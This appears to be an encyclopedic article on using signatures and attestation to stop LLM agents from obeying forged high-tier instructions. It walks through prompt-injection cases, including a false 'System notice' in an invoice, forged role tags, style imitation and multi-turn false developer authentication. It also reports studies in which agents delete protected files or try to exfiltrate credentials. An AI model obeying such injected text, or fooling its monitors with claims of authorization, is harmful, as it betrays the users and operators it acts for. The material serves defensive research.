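# Cryptographic attestation of instruction tiers among LLM agents

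## Instruction tiers and what a signature could add

Cryptographic attestation of instruction tiers is a family of proposals for protecting AI agents against forged instructions. An agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on someone's behalf by calling tools in a loop. Some of the text it produces makes other software act, for example by sending an email or paying a bill. Developers want the model to rank instructions by source, and the rank of an instruction's source is its tier. The company that built an application should outrank the person using it, and both should outrank a web page the model opens. But all these instructions reach the model as one stream of text, and a web page can contain a sentence worded exactly like an order from the developer. The proposals bind each instruction to its source and tier with a tag or signature that software can check and an outsider cannot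 forge.

Suppose a company runs an expenses assistant. In its standing instructions, called the developer prompt, the developers have told it to reimburse claims of up to 500 euros that come with a receipt and to send anything larger to a manager. A planning agent reads each request and invoice and decides on the steps, and a payments agent on another server makes the transfers. An employee, the user, types a request and uploads a hotel invoice for 480 euros. A paragraph in small print under the total, headed "System notice", says that the finance department has lifted the limit for this hotel and that the assistant should pay 4,800 euros to a new account. Nobody in finance wrote it. If the planning agent acts on it, the invoice has worked as a prompt injection, which is text in a low-tier source that a model treats as an instruction it should obey.

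### From several sources to one sequence

A model's harness is the ordinary software around it that assembles its input, stores its memory and runs its tool calls. *Inside the Prompt* (Yeung, 2026), an article for the security company HiddenLayer, describes how the input is assembled in two steps. The harness first splits each message into tokens, which are fragments of words that each have a number in the model's vocabulary. It then joins the messages into one block and puts a role tag in front of each to mark its source. These tags are made of special tokens, which might begin at number 128,001 in a model with 128,000 ordinary tokens.

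The software converts the text to tokens before it adds the tags, which offers protection because a user who types the characters of a tag gets ordinary tokens instead of the special ones. Yeung reports that in OpenAI's GPT-4o, the opening of a system message takes three tokens when the harness adds it and thirteen when someone types the same characters. The word "system" is the same token in both. Yeung also reports that many models respond to the typed copy as if it had some of the real tag's force.

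A tag has no effect until a model is trained to respond to it. After its first training on internet text, a model only continues whatever it receives. Developers then fine-tune it on many tagged conversations until it answers in the assistant's role. In the expenses example, the planning agent's input is one sequence containing the developer prompt, the employee's request and the invoice, each behind its own tag, with the false notice inside the invoice. The harness has labelled every part correctly, but whether the notice succeeds depends on what the model does with the labels.

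### What the instruction hierarchy asks

Telling the sources of instructions apart is a different skill from ranking them. Yeung gives an example in which a system message forbids questions about a firm called HiddenBank, but the model answers when the user asks about it. *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2025) traces prompt injection to this weakness, because LLMs often give tokens from different sources equal priority.

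The usual remedy is an instruction hierarchy, an ordering of tiers that developers train or tell a model to follow. The idea goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), in which Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that a model should put system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools. Their training examples taught the model to follow lower-tier instructions that were consistent with higher-tier ones and ignore those that conflicted. According to Kariyappa and Suh, most later defences share the same procedure. Developers fix the number and order of privilege levels, build a training set of conflicting instructions, change the model so that each token is marked with its level, and train it to favour the higher level. The mark can be a special token at the start of a passage, or a learned vector that the model adds to the representation of every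 token in it.

OpenAI publishes its own ordering in the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI (2025) explained in an earlier version that broad goals alone cannot dictate what to do in complex cases where they conflict. Each policy in the document and each outside instruction therefore has an authority level, and according to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the model should put the letter and spirit of the higher level first. For example, no user or developer can override the rule against helping someone with a bomb, but a user can set aside a default against abuse by asking the model to roast them.

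The levels, from highest to lowest, are root, system, developer, user and guideline. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date this order to September 2025, when the company renamed the top level from "platform" to "root" and placed it above "system", which had previously shared its rank. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on 29 October 2026, which regrouped the document around five values. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the changelog lists an update to the chain of command, OpenAI's name for the rules on which instructions apply and which prevail. The update seems not to have changed the order. The blogger thezvi compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and judged the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged". In the expenses example, the 500-euro limit is therefore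 at developer tier and the employee's request is at user tier.

thezvi notes that the Model Spec is the only source of root-level instructions, so no message that arrives during a conversation can hold that rank, whoever signed it. The Model Spec also contains rules at lower levels. Its October revision moved the principle on controlling side effects from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. A signed record would therefore have to state a rule's tier as well as its author. Tier lists also differ. Kariyappa and Suh use three levels, with system and user instructions together at the top, data below them, and the model's own responses last. A label such as "level 1" would mean different things to two companies that had adopted different lists.

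OpenAI's five levels include no separate level for tool output. In October 2025 OpenAI clarified that models may in some cases treat a relevant tool output as having implicit authority, where this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. The expenses assistant needs that allowance when the employee writes "pay this invoice", because it has to take the amount and the payee from the invoice. The request gives authority to those details but not to the false notice in the same document. Marking text by source cannot separate the two, because they come from the same source.

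Published orderings are also statements of intent. OpenAI conceded at the October release that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* plays a large part in training its Claude models and comes with a similar warning that their behaviour might not always match it. In the text published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. That is sensible advice when Claude has only the text to go on, but any genuine message from Anthropic that arrived this way would meet the same suspicion as a fake, because the wording alone cannot prove who sent it.

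### Four terms from cryptography

Cryptography can supply the missing evidence in several forms. The simplest is a message authentication code (MAC), a short tag *t* that a program computes from a message *m* and a secret key *k*:

t = MAC(k, m)

To check a message authentication code (MAC), the receiver recomputes the tag with the key it shares with the sender and compares the two tags. A planning agent can send "pay 480 euros to the hotel" with a tag, and the payments agent will reject the message if anyone has changed 480 to 4,800 on the way. Because anyone who can check a MAC can also produce one, an auditor who is shown a tagged order by the payments agent cannot tell which of the two agents made it.

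A digital signature removes that ambiguity by splitting the key in two. The signer uses a private key *sk*, and everyone else uses the matching public key *pk*, which can check signatures but is useless for making them:

s = Sign(sk, m)

Verify(pk, m, s) = accept or reject

The finance department could sign the developer prompt once, and both agents and the auditor could check the signature without being able to sign a new prompt.

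Cryptographers consider either tool secure only if an attacker who has collected valid tags or signatures on any number of messages, including ones the attacker chose, still has only a negligible chance of producing a valid one for a new message. This standard covers the origin and integrity of the exact bytes. It does not ensure that the message is true, secret or recent, so a copy of an order signed last month still verifies today.

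An attestation is a signed statement, here usually that a text came from a named principal at a named tier. A principal is the person, organisation or service in whose name someone issues an instruction. The employee in the example has no key and types into a browser, so the company's login service might sign a statement that this request came from her account, at user tier, at 10.14 on Tuesday. Because the service signs the statement rather than the employee, an agent that relies on it depends on how carefully the service checked who she was.

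Remote attestation is hardware-backed evidence of which software is running on a distant machine. The machine's processor computes a hash of the program it loads, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The company could require this evidence from the payments agent's server before sending it any orders. A valid attestation identifies the program, but does not show whether the program has a fault or who wrote the text it is handling.

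### What the attacker can and cannot do

The proposals make sense only against an attacker who can write into documents, an agent's stored memory and the messages that pass between agents, but who holds no signing key and does not control the harness. In the example, the attacker might be the hotel, a colleague who can edit the notes that the planning agent consults, or an intruder who can insert a message into the queue between the two servers. It might also be the employee, who is authorized to give instructions at user tier but wants to give them at developer tier.

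Kariyappa and Suh put the attack in a formula that shows where the trouble starts. The model *M* receives legitimate instructions *I*, harmless data *D* and the attacker's text *D′*, and returns an output:

O = M(I + D + D′)

Let A(O, I) measure, from 0 to 1, how well the output *O* follows an instruction *I*. The attacker, who can choose only *D′*, wants A(O, I′) to be high for an instruction *I′* of their own. The defender wants A(O, I) to stay high under attack and the answers to stay good when there is no attack. In the expenses example, *I* is the developer prompt with the employee's request, *D* is the lines of the real invoice, and *D′* is the false notice. The plus sign joins two runs of tokens end to end, which keeps no record of their origin beyond the role tags. A signature therefore has to be verified before the tokens are joined, while the message is still a separate object with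 its own bytes. Verification is exact arithmetic on those bytes, so a gateway, an ordinary program outside the model, verifies records before they enter the model's input.

Computer security has long-established terms for this arrangement. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines the trusted computing base as the code and data whose integrity and confidentiality an attacker cannot affect. Within that base, a reference monitor approves or rejects requests from the untrusted parts of the system. The principle of complete mediation requires the monitor to check every request, whatever it approved earlier. The assumption that the attacker does not control the harness places the harness and its keys in the trusted base. The gateway acts as a reference monitor for text entering the model. A tool gate, a program outside the model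 that checks authority before a tool call runs, does the same for the model's actions.

Christodorescu and colleagues count the model as a major component of the trusted base in today's agents. Because it behaves probabilistically, they think provable defences built on it may be impossible. If a monitor refuses 99 per cent of forbidden requests, an attacker can search for wording that falls into the remaining one per cent. A signature check always returns the same answer for the same input, but if a model then acts on that answer, the whole system is as uncertain as the model.

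They also point out that outside text has to be able to change an agent's behaviour. For example, an agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation. They compare this to a program that loads new code while it runs. A rule that the model must ignore everything unsigned would block the false notice, but it would also prevent the assistant from reading the amount on the invoice.

### When a signature adds anything

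Suppose a single program runs the whole expenses assistant. It reads the developer prompt from its own files, receives the employee's request over a logged-in session, fetches the invoice through its own tool call and then calls the model. Because it records where each piece came from, it can attach the right role tags without signatures. Signing each piece and then checking its own signature would add no information. An attacker outside the program could not alter the labels even if they were unsigned, and an attacker inside it would also have the signing key. The false notice would arrive correctly labelled as part of a tool's output. If the model still obeyed it, the fault would be in how the model handled a correct label, and a signature would not fix that.

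The situation is different when text crosses a network, a store or a border between organisations before a model uses it. Most companies already protect the network with Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web addresses. If each server presents a certificate, TLS assures the payments agent that the bytes came from the planning agent's server and were not altered in transit. This assurance ends with the connection and covers only the last sender. A message from the planning agent may contain a rule from finance, a request from the employee and a line from the invoice, all in the planning agent's words. If the false notice has misled the planning agent into writing that finance has lifted the limit, TLS delivers that claim securely without checking whether it came from finance.

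Message authentication attaches the evidence to the text itself. If finance signed every change to the limit, the payments agent could require that signed record before paying 4,800 euros, and the planning agent would not have one. This check would work however many servers had handled the record. According to thezvi, OpenAI's October revision bars its models from getting around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step. The receiving agent can check a signature, but it cannot see whether the agent upstream has followed that rule.

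Storage raises the same problem over a longer time. The developer prompt may sit in a database for months, and a secure connection proves which database answered but not who last edited the row. A signature made when finance approved the prompt reveals any later edit by someone without the key. It does not reveal that someone has restored an older signed version, which an attacker could exploit. According to thezvi, a later instruction in OpenAI's scheme overrides an earlier one at the same level, so an attacker could displace the current order by resending an old one as a new message.

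Both problems have a simpler solution if everything belongs to one company. The database can record who wrote each row and refuse edits from anyone else, and the servers can pass tier labels along with the text. Programs under one operator that accept one another's claims about where data came from form a trust domain. Inside it, such labels do much of what signatures would do, without keys to distribute and guard. But they don't protect the company against its own intermediaries. Any program in the chain, or anyone who can edit the label table, can promote a piece of text from user tier to developer tier, and programs downstream will not detect the change.

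That trade-off disappears between organisations. If a bank runs the payments agent, it has no reason to accept a label from the company's database and no access to the log that would support it. A shared MAC key would let the bank check orders, but it would also let the bank write them, so a MAC would be poor evidence in a dispute over 4,800 euros. The bank can verify a signature from the finance department by itself and keep it as evidence. It would still have to decide what the company's "developer tier" means in its own system and which keys may sign for it.

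## How low-tier text passes for a high-tier instruction

An attacker without a signing key can still write text that a model obeys as if it came from a higher tier. The text can claim authority outright, copy the style of a trusted role, or contain forged role tags. An attacker who talks to the model directly can also persuade it to treat a false identity as proven. A signature check at the gateway stops only some of these attempts, and how the text arrives matters as much as its wording.

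In the expenses example, an intruder might put a message in the queue between the two servers and mark it as an order from finance. The payments agent's gateway would find no valid signature and drop the message. But the false notice in the hotel invoice does not have to pass that check, because the gateway admits the whole invoice as data.

### A plain claim of authority

The most direct approach is to claim a rank or a permission, for example that the finance director has approved a payment. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured how much such a claim affects safety monitors, which are models that approve or refuse proposed actions. Hu gave nine open-weight models requests from two benchmarks, with and without a note that a supervisor reported the action as authorized. The note raised the average approval rate from 15.6 to 29.8 per cent on 754 harmful requests from WildGuard,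 and from 53.0 to 73.5 per cent on 250 unsafe tool calls from ATBench.

Approval rose further, to 36.5 and 76.4 per cent, when the note described the authorization as verified, although nobody had verified it. A gateway that reported its results to the model in ordinary words would have the same problem, because an attacker could write those words too.

It is harder to tell whether a model obeys because of the claimed authority or would have obeyed anyway. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested this with a file-management agent that could delete files. The agent's memory held a genuine record with an instruction to preserve a project directory, and Leong added a second record that cited an invented authority and requested a cleanup. The system prompt told the agent to consult its memory and did not forbid deletion. Leong ran 50 wordings ten times each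 on 29 endpoints (an endpoint is a model as a service offers it under a given name) and obtained 14,294 valid trials.

The success rate depends heavily on what counts as success:

| What counts as a successful attack | Average over 29 endpoints | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| A delete call that names the protected directory | 1.21% | 0.5–2.1% |
| A delete call that would also cover it, for example on its parent directory | 12.9% | 6.6–20.1% |
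| Any delete call | 20.2% | 11.4–29.9% |

None of the 50 wordings named a directory, so the agent had to choose one, and it usually chose the parent of the protected one. The first rule, which Leong fixed before collecting data, counted those calls as unsuccessful attacks. On a real file system, deleting the parent would normally remove the protected directory too. The 12.9 per cent figure is therefore closer to the harm, but Leong chose the rule behind it after seeing the data, and the deletions were simulated. The forged record clearly had an effect under all three rules, since the rates without it were between 0.07 and 0.75 per cent. The effect varied widely among endpoints. Under the second rule, eight never failed and thirteen failed in more than 5 per cent of trials.

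In another set of trials, the system prompt gave the agent read-only access and explicitly prohibited deletion. With 50 new wordings, 15 models made the forbidden call in 1.76 per cent of 7,500 trials. Leong changed both the prompt and the wordings, so the result does not show how much protection the prohibition alone gave.

These figures come from the version of 20 October 2026, which withdraws several claims of the first version. The first version gave the 1.21 per cent rate without the other two. It also used a keyword search to measure how often models detected the forgery, and reported that GPT-4.1-mini detected it in 98.7 per cent of trials and deleted files in 99.3 per cent. The search had mostly matched sentences in which the model denied that anything was forged. When Leong repeated the test and had two other models judge the answers, at most one of GPT-4.1-mini's 150 responses treated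 the claim as fabricated. Leong also withdrew claims that vendors had been notified of the findings and that the code and data were public. Outsiders cannot yet check the new figures against the underlying records.

The wording tests show why a success rate should not be used to measure a model's belief in authority. GPT-5.5 deleted nothing in 119 trials with a record full of authority markers. When Leong replaced the record with a calm maintenance request that claimed no authority, the same model deleted files in 84.0 per cent of 150 trials. Three other mild wordings succeeded in 80.7 to 100 per cent of trials. Because the maintenance request made no claim of authority for the model to believe, its higher success rate does not show that a quiet claim works better than a loud one.

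Leong ran a control on ten endpoints that supports this reading. A colleague with no stated role or priority casually asked for the files to be deleted because they were old scratch files. Each endpoint deleted them in between 71 and 150 of 150 trials, and six did so more often than they had for the forged authority record. The system prompt did not forbid deletion, and this version had no record asking for the files to be kept, so the agents broke no rule by complying. Leong interprets the result as readiness to act on unverified memory content. Because the colleague gave a reason, the comparison does not isolate the effect of authority.

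Claimed authority had a clearer effect when a rule prohibited the requested action. In a further test, the system prompt gave the assistant read-only access, the user asked for a deletion every time, and only the memory record varied. A record claiming temporarily elevated permissions led to a delete call in 53 of 150 trials, and 50 of those 53 were on GPT-4.1-mini. A record of equal length that gave an operational reason for the deletion led to no delete calls.

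*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found similar obedience to an unauthorized user in a hiring experiment. Four models screened 56 CVs while the user asked them to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist the candidate. The models complied 65 per cent of the time when the prompt contained no information about where the request came from. Either a ban on changing the instructions or a set of rules about which roles could change them reduced compliance to 6 per cent.

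Asking a model to check a claim itself gives inconsistent results. Leong tried two instructions that told the model to analyse its context before acting. Under one, GPT-4.1-mini questioned the forged record in 141 of 150 trials and deleted files in 6. Under the other, which was longer and ended by telling the model to proceed with the user's request, it never questioned the record and deleted files in all 150. There were also false alarms, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagging a harmless maintenance note in all 150 trials.

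A signature check avoids these errors because it ignores the wording. If a gateway requires a signature on every memory record, it drops both the colleague's polite request and the forged order. In Leong's sandbox test, external checks rejected every unsigned record before a model saw it. But the gateway cannot demand a signature from finance on a hotel invoice, and it has to admit messages from a genuine user. If the employee in the example types that she is the system administrator, the login service's statement correctly puts her message at user tier. The model then receives a false claim with an accurate label, and the signature does not determine which one the model follows.

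### Sounding like a trusted role

Text can also pass for a higher tier by reading like something that tier would produce. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, ICML 2026) examines how this happens inside the model. Its main tool is a role probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal state which role the model has assigned to each token.

A probe trained on real conversations would be hard to interpret. A user's message has a user tag and also reads like a user's message, so the probe could be picking up either. Ye and colleagues therefore took 250 passages of ordinary web text and put each one behind five different tags, for the system, the user, the model's own reasoning, its final answer and the output of a tool. This gave about 1,250 sequences per model, with the same text under every tag. They ran the model on these sequences and recorded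 the vector *h* that represents each token of the passage at a given layer. They left out the tag tokens themselves, then trained a logistic regression to identify the tag from the vector. For a new token *t*, the probe gives a probability for each role. The one for the user role is:

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t)

Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect a tag has on the text that follows it, so it should have nothing to detect in text without tags.

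Ye and colleagues then ran gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a short conversation about growing tomatoes. With the correct tags, the reasoning passages scored 85 per cent on the probe for the reasoning role, and the user's messages scored 3 per cent. With the tags removed, the reasoning still scored 83 per cent. With the entire conversation tagged as user text, the reasoning scored 85 per cent on the reasoning probe and 2 per cent on the user probe. Style and tags evidently produce the same kind of internal signal, and style is stronger when the two conflict.

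The result held for text written by users. Ye and colleagues put the users' messages from 200 conversations behind tool tags and tested four open-weight models. Userness stayed between 76 and 88 per cent, while the score for the tool role stayed below 20 per cent. This matters for any proposal based on signatures, because a gateway can only ensure that the false notice in the invoice carries the correct tool tag.

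To test whether the confusion affects behaviour, the researchers added forged reasoning, written to sound like the target model's own, to 313 harmful requests. Six models complied with at most 4 per cent of the requests without the forged reasoning and about 60 per cent with it. The models were responding mainly to how the reasoning sounded. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones, but success fell from 61 to 10 per cent when another model rewrote the forged reasoning in ordinary prose without changing the argument.

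A second experiment was closer to an ordinary prompt injection. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page in which the researchers had hidden a command to send a file of credentials to an outside server. They used the same command every time but placed it in one of 212 templates, which attributed it to the user, to a tool or to no source. They measured Userness on the words of the command alone. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent tried to send the file 2 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70 per cent in the group with the highest.

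Part of this could reflect better templates, since a template that names the user as the source might persuade the model for other reasons. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic regression that controlled for the role each template declared. Userness still predicted success, and a rise of 0.1 multiplied the odds by about 1.8. This is a correlation on a single model. The rewriting experiment is better evidence that style causes the failure, because it changed the style but not the argument. The probes covered only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters.

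Position in the input matters too, at least in gpt-oss-20b, which represented text near the beginning as system text whatever its tag. A correctly tagged system message that began at the hundredth token scored only about 5 per cent on the probe for the system role. If the harness inserts a developer instruction late, the model could therefore fail to represent it as high-tier, even after a gateway has verified it.

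Signing the invoice would not protect against imitation of style, because the hotel's signature would cover the whole document, including the false notice.

### Forged delimiters and role tags

An attacker can also write text that looks like the end of one message and the start of another. As Yeung described, a typed copy of a role tag reaches the model as ordinary tokens. The model could therefore reliably identify the current role by finding the last real special token and reading the role name after it. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) states that a network with only two layers could apply this rule.

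Large models nevertheless fail to apply it. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) found in *ChatInject* that forged role tags in tool output raised average attack success from 5.18 to 32.05 per cent on AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection against agents. Edelman and colleagues tested newer models on AgentDojo. To control for what each model would do anyway, they first recorded how often it carried out a malicious task when the real user asked for it. They then put the same request in tool output, disguised as a new message from the user. The forged request succeeded 96 per cent as often as the real one for GPT-5.4 and 104 per cent as often for Claude Opus 5. The lowest figure among six models was 63 per cent, for Claude Opus 4.8.

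In a second set of tasks, the injected text made ordinary user requests, such as forwarding an email. The attack succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time on every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the rate was 72.5 per cent. The researchers let the attacker put any characters into the tool output without filtering, whereas a real tool might strip out some of the forged tags.

They attribute this to training. In ordinary training conversations, the real tags, layout and style all point to the same role, so a model can get every example right by relying on whichever cue is easiest to learn. Edelman and colleagues tested these cues separately by asking models whether a snippet came from a tool. In one version, the style was misleading and there were no forged tags. In the other, forged tags surrounded random web text that gave no hint of its source. Gemini 3.6 Flash was hardly ever wrong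 on the first version but failed on the second. GPT-5.4 was wrong more often on the first. Style is therefore a strong cue, but models also respond to forged tags, and how much they rely on each varies by model. This qualifies the account by Ye and colleagues, which attributes role confusion mainly to style.

The same study suggests that a model can improve against one kind of attack and remain open to the other. The researchers trained a two-layer model to resist misleading style. It learned to do so by relying on the layout, and it then treated forged tags as genuine. They found a similar gap in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model. Training it on forged tags did not improve its resistance to misleading style. Training it on misleading style helped slightly against a few forged tags, but not against those in Qwen's own format.

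A forged tag cannot create a new record at the gateway, because the software handles the invoice as one object with one source, however many message boundaries someone has typed into it. The forgery succeeds later, when the harness joins the tokens and the model treats part of the invoice as a separate message. A filter for text that resembles role tags could reduce the risk, but it would check content and work without any signature. It would also have to recognise many variants, since Edelman and colleagues tried several styles of forged tag on each model and used the most effective.

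Edelman and colleagues built a detector that uses the text's true role, which the software always has available. The detector compares this role with a probe's reading of the model's internal state and raises an alarm when they disagree. In their tests, it separated clean from attacked inputs almost perfectly, though it cannot catch an injection that does not imitate a role. If the text came from another company's server, a signature could supply the true role.

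### A claim of identity that becomes settled

In conversation, an attacker can establish a false identity over several turns. Suppose the employee tells the expenses assistant that she wrote its developer prompt. The assistant replies that it cannot confirm this. She invites it to test her, and it asks about the rules on receipts and spending limits, which are all in the staff handbook. She answers correctly, and the assistant concludes that she must be the developer.

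Abbas and Xu (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, tried this sequence on five models: ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 through their normal chat interfaces, and Llama 3.2 on a local computer. The user first claimed to have helped develop the model and asked whether it could confirm this from the conversation alone. The user then asked for ten questions that would tell a real developer from an ordinary user. Abbas and Xu prepared the answers elsewhere from public documentation and general engineering knowledge, and supplied no login, employee record or signature. Finally, they asked the model whether it considered the claim verified, not verified or impossible to verify. The sequence with Llama was longer and did not ask for one of these verdicts.

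All five models rejected the bare claim. Claude then refused to set a test because it had no way to check the answers. The other four set one, and three of them accepted the identity. ChatGPT concluded that the answers showed knowledge but could not prove identity. Qwen and Mistral returned "Verified", and Qwen welcomed the user back and offered to help with the codebase. Llama also accepted the user as its developer. Abbas and Xu report a single outcome for each model, so it is unclear from these results how often any of them would do the same again.

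Abbas and Xu call the result conversational false authentication. The procedure is circular because the same model writes the questions, decides what a good answer looks like and marks the answers. Harder questions would not fix this, because anyone with access to leaked documents, a helpful colleague or another model could answer them, and the questioning model has no independent record to check the answers against.

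The false verdict gave the user no new access. Qwen and Mistral replied that it changed neither their permissions nor their refusals, but these replies were not a test of their tools. Llama's replies included purported details of its internal settings, some of which did not match the machine it was running on. It still refused to give out server names, keys and other secrets.

The company's login service can sign a statement that a particular account belongs to a developer, which the quiz cannot establish. The gateway can then refuse to record anyone as a developer without that statement, whatever the user answers or the model concludes. The model's verdict remains in the conversation, though, and the model may rely on it in later replies. It would be more dangerous if the harness copied the verdict into memory as an established fact, which Abbas and Xu warn about but did not observe. Hu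 found that several monitors approved risky actions far more often once a note had lost its "unverified" mark.

### What the gateway can stop

The table assumes a gateway that requires a valid signature from the right principal on any record marked with a tier above data. The gateway admits other text, such as invoices and web pages, as data, and a logged-in user's messages at user tier.

| Route | Sent as a separate record claiming a higher tier | Placed inside text that the gateway has to admit |
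|---|---|---|
| Plain claim of authority | Stopped, because the record lacks the claimed principal's signature | Not stopped; the model may act on the claim, or on a plain request with no claim at all |
| Imitation of a trusted role's style | Stopped, whatever the style | Not stopped; the label is correct but the model may follow the style |
| Forged delimiters or role tags | Stopped, because typed tags cannot supply a signature | Not stopped; the model may treat part of the text as a new message, and only a separate filter can remove the tags |
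| Conversational claim of identity | Stopped, if the system accepts identity only from the login service's signed statement | Not stopped; the model may still accept the identity within the conversation |

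## Signing an instruction and verifying it

Suppose a conference hotel has charged an employee 900 euros, and the finance department makes an exception to the 500-euro limit by ordering the payments agent to "pay the hotel 900 euros". If finance signs only those words, the payments agent can verify that finance once wrote them, but it can't tell what tier the order has, which claim it belongs to, or whether another server has already paid. The record has to include this information, and the signature has to cover it, because an attacker can change anything the signature doesn't cover.

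### The fields of the record

Each field in the table blocks a particular attack.

| Field | Example | What an attacker could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Pay the hotel 900 euros | Change the amount or the payee |
| Tier | Developer | Relabel a user's request as a developer instruction |
| Issuer | Finance department | Pass off one person's instruction as another's, where one service signs for both |
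| Intended recipient | Payments agent, live system | Send the live system an order that finance wrote for the test system |
| Session | Claim 7316 | Use the approval for a different claim |
| Time of issue | 3 November 2026, 10.00 | Deliver an old order after a newer one, so that it looks like the latest |
| Expiry | 3 November 2026, 10.30 | Hold back an unused order and deliver it months later |
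| Nonce | 16 random bytes | Deliver the same order twice |

A nonce is a value that the recipient accepts only once. A record that expires still needs one, because an attacker can resend the record before it expires. Keyfactor's *What is Prompt Signing?*, an article from a company that sells signing software, relies on a time limit to stop replays. It suggests seconds to minutes for live conversations and up to hours for batch jobs. In its example, an attacker captures a signed order to transfer money and sends it again days later. The time limit stops that copy, but a copy sent one minute after the original would pass if the order were still valid.

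The nonce closes this gap if the recipient stores it. *JSON Web Signature (JWS)* (Jones, Bradley and Sakimura, 2015), a standard format for signed data, advises applications to include a unique identifier in the signed data and check that they have not acted on it before. The expiry keeps the list of old nonces short, since the gateway can delete a nonce once its record has expired. If the payments agent runs on several servers, they need to share the list, because otherwise each server would accept the order once.

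A version number suits the developer prompt better than a nonce, because the harness loads that prompt for every conversation. The gateway stores the highest version it has accepted and rejects anything lower, so restoring last year's signed prompt to the database doesn't help an attacker. That number must be kept where the attacker can't edit it.

The recipient field matters because anyone who holds a signed record can use it. Programs that call Amazon Web Services (AWS) authenticate each request with a MAC, and Valsorda points out that anyone who receives the request can run it. Developers sometimes want this, for example so they can let a customer download one file without sharing their own credentials. A payment order should work in only one place, so it has to name that place, and every recipient has to check the name.

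### Prompt Fencing, a published format

Peh (2025), in *Prompt Fencing*, specifies a format with some of these fields. The application divides a prompt into segments and wraps each one in an XML element called a fence. The content *C* is the text of the segment. The metadata *M* must include a type (instructions, content or data) and a rating (trusted, partially trusted or untrusted). It can also include a source, which is a free string, and a timestamp. The signer sorts the metadata alphabetically, joins it to the content, computes a SHA-256 hash of the result and signs the hash with Ed25519, a signature scheme whose signatures are 64 bytes long:

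s = Sign(sk, SHA-256(C || M))

The symbol || means that one string directly follows the other. In the expenses example, the application would sign the developer prompt as trusted instructions and the hotel invoice as untrusted content. The signature on the invoice ties the text to the label "untrusted", so that nobody can change the label later. It is not an endorsement of what the hotel wrote.

A gateway checks the fences before the model sees the prompt. It extracts the content and metadata, sorts the metadata again, recomputes the hash and verifies the signature. If every fence passes, it sends the prompt to the model, with or without the signatures. The model only has to respect the labels. Peh reports that none of 300 injections succeeded when the prompt told two models to do this, but that result concerns the models' behaviour, not the signatures.

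Signing and verifying an instruction adds little running time. On a 2020 MacBook, a request with two fences took 1.30 milliseconds to sign and 0.94 to verify, a total of 2.24 milliseconds, or about 0.04 per cent of the average running time. Peh estimates that a single signature operation takes 30 to 150 microseconds on a modern processor, so XML handling and the JavaScript runtime probably account for much of the total. Ouyang and Hou (2026) report less than a millisecond per operation for *Memlineage*, a system that signs every entry in an agent's memory.

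There is much less evidence on forged boundaries. Peh tested one case, in which the untrusted text closed its own fence and opened a fake trusted one with an invalid signature. The gateway rejected it, as expected from the mathematics. One case is little evidence of how the prototype's parser, which uses regular expressions, handles unusual input. The experiments also used the same signing key for every fence, so they could not test whether the gateway would stop a program entitled to sign only untrusted content from signing something as trusted.

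The format also has no recipient, session, expiry or nonce, so a fence copied from last month's prompt would still verify today, and in any other application that accepts the same key.

*A2AS* (2025) describes a lighter format that puts a hash of a prompt's origin, content and metadata in the tags around the user's message. If the hash uses no secret key, anyone who knows how to compute it can produce a correct hash for their own text. Adding a secret key would make the hash a MAC. The hash in the published example has eight hexadecimal digits, or 32 bits, so a random guess would succeed about once in four billion attempts.

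### The order of the checks

A gateway that receives a record with all eight fields could verify it as follows:

1. Parse the record strictly, and reject it if a field is missing, malformed or present twice.
2. Look up the issuer in the gateway's own registry to find its public key, its signature algorithm and the tiers for which the key may sign.
3. Verify the signature over all the fields.
4. Check that the key may sign for the tier that the record claims.
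5. Check that the recipient and session are the right ones.
6. Check that the time of issue is not in the future and that the expiry has not passed.
7. Check that the nonce is new and add it to the list, in a single operation.
8. Give the harness the text and tier from the record that has just passed.

In the second step, the gateway must not take the key from the message. A JWS header can contain a public key, and a gateway that accepted it would accept a signature that an attacker made with their own key. Jones and colleagues warn that a signature does not establish who signed the message unless the verifier has authenticated where the key came from. The header can also name the algorithm "none", which means the record has no protection.

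The fourth step makes the signature evidence of a tier. If *T(pk)* is the set of tiers for which the owner of the public key *pk* may sign, the gateway accepts a record *r* with signature *s* only if:

Verify(pk, r, s) = accept and tier(r) ∈ T(pk)

The same requirement appears in *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE)*, an Internet Engineering Task Force standard for signing compact binary data. After checking the signature, the application must confirm that the key belongs to the named signer and that the signer has the necessary authority. The algorithm in Prompt Fencing omits this step. It takes one public key and returns the metadata as valid, whatever rating it contains. Peh recommends separate keys for different levels of trust in real deployments, but these help only if the gateway has a record of which ratings each key covers.

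Keyfactor checks the signer's authority after checking the signature, so a financial order signed by an engineer would fail even if the signature were valid. It also recommends that a central signing service refuse to sign anything outside a person's authority. A bank that receives the order still needs its own list of keys and tiers because it cannot see how the company's signing service applies its rules, though within one company the service might seem to make the later authority check redundant.

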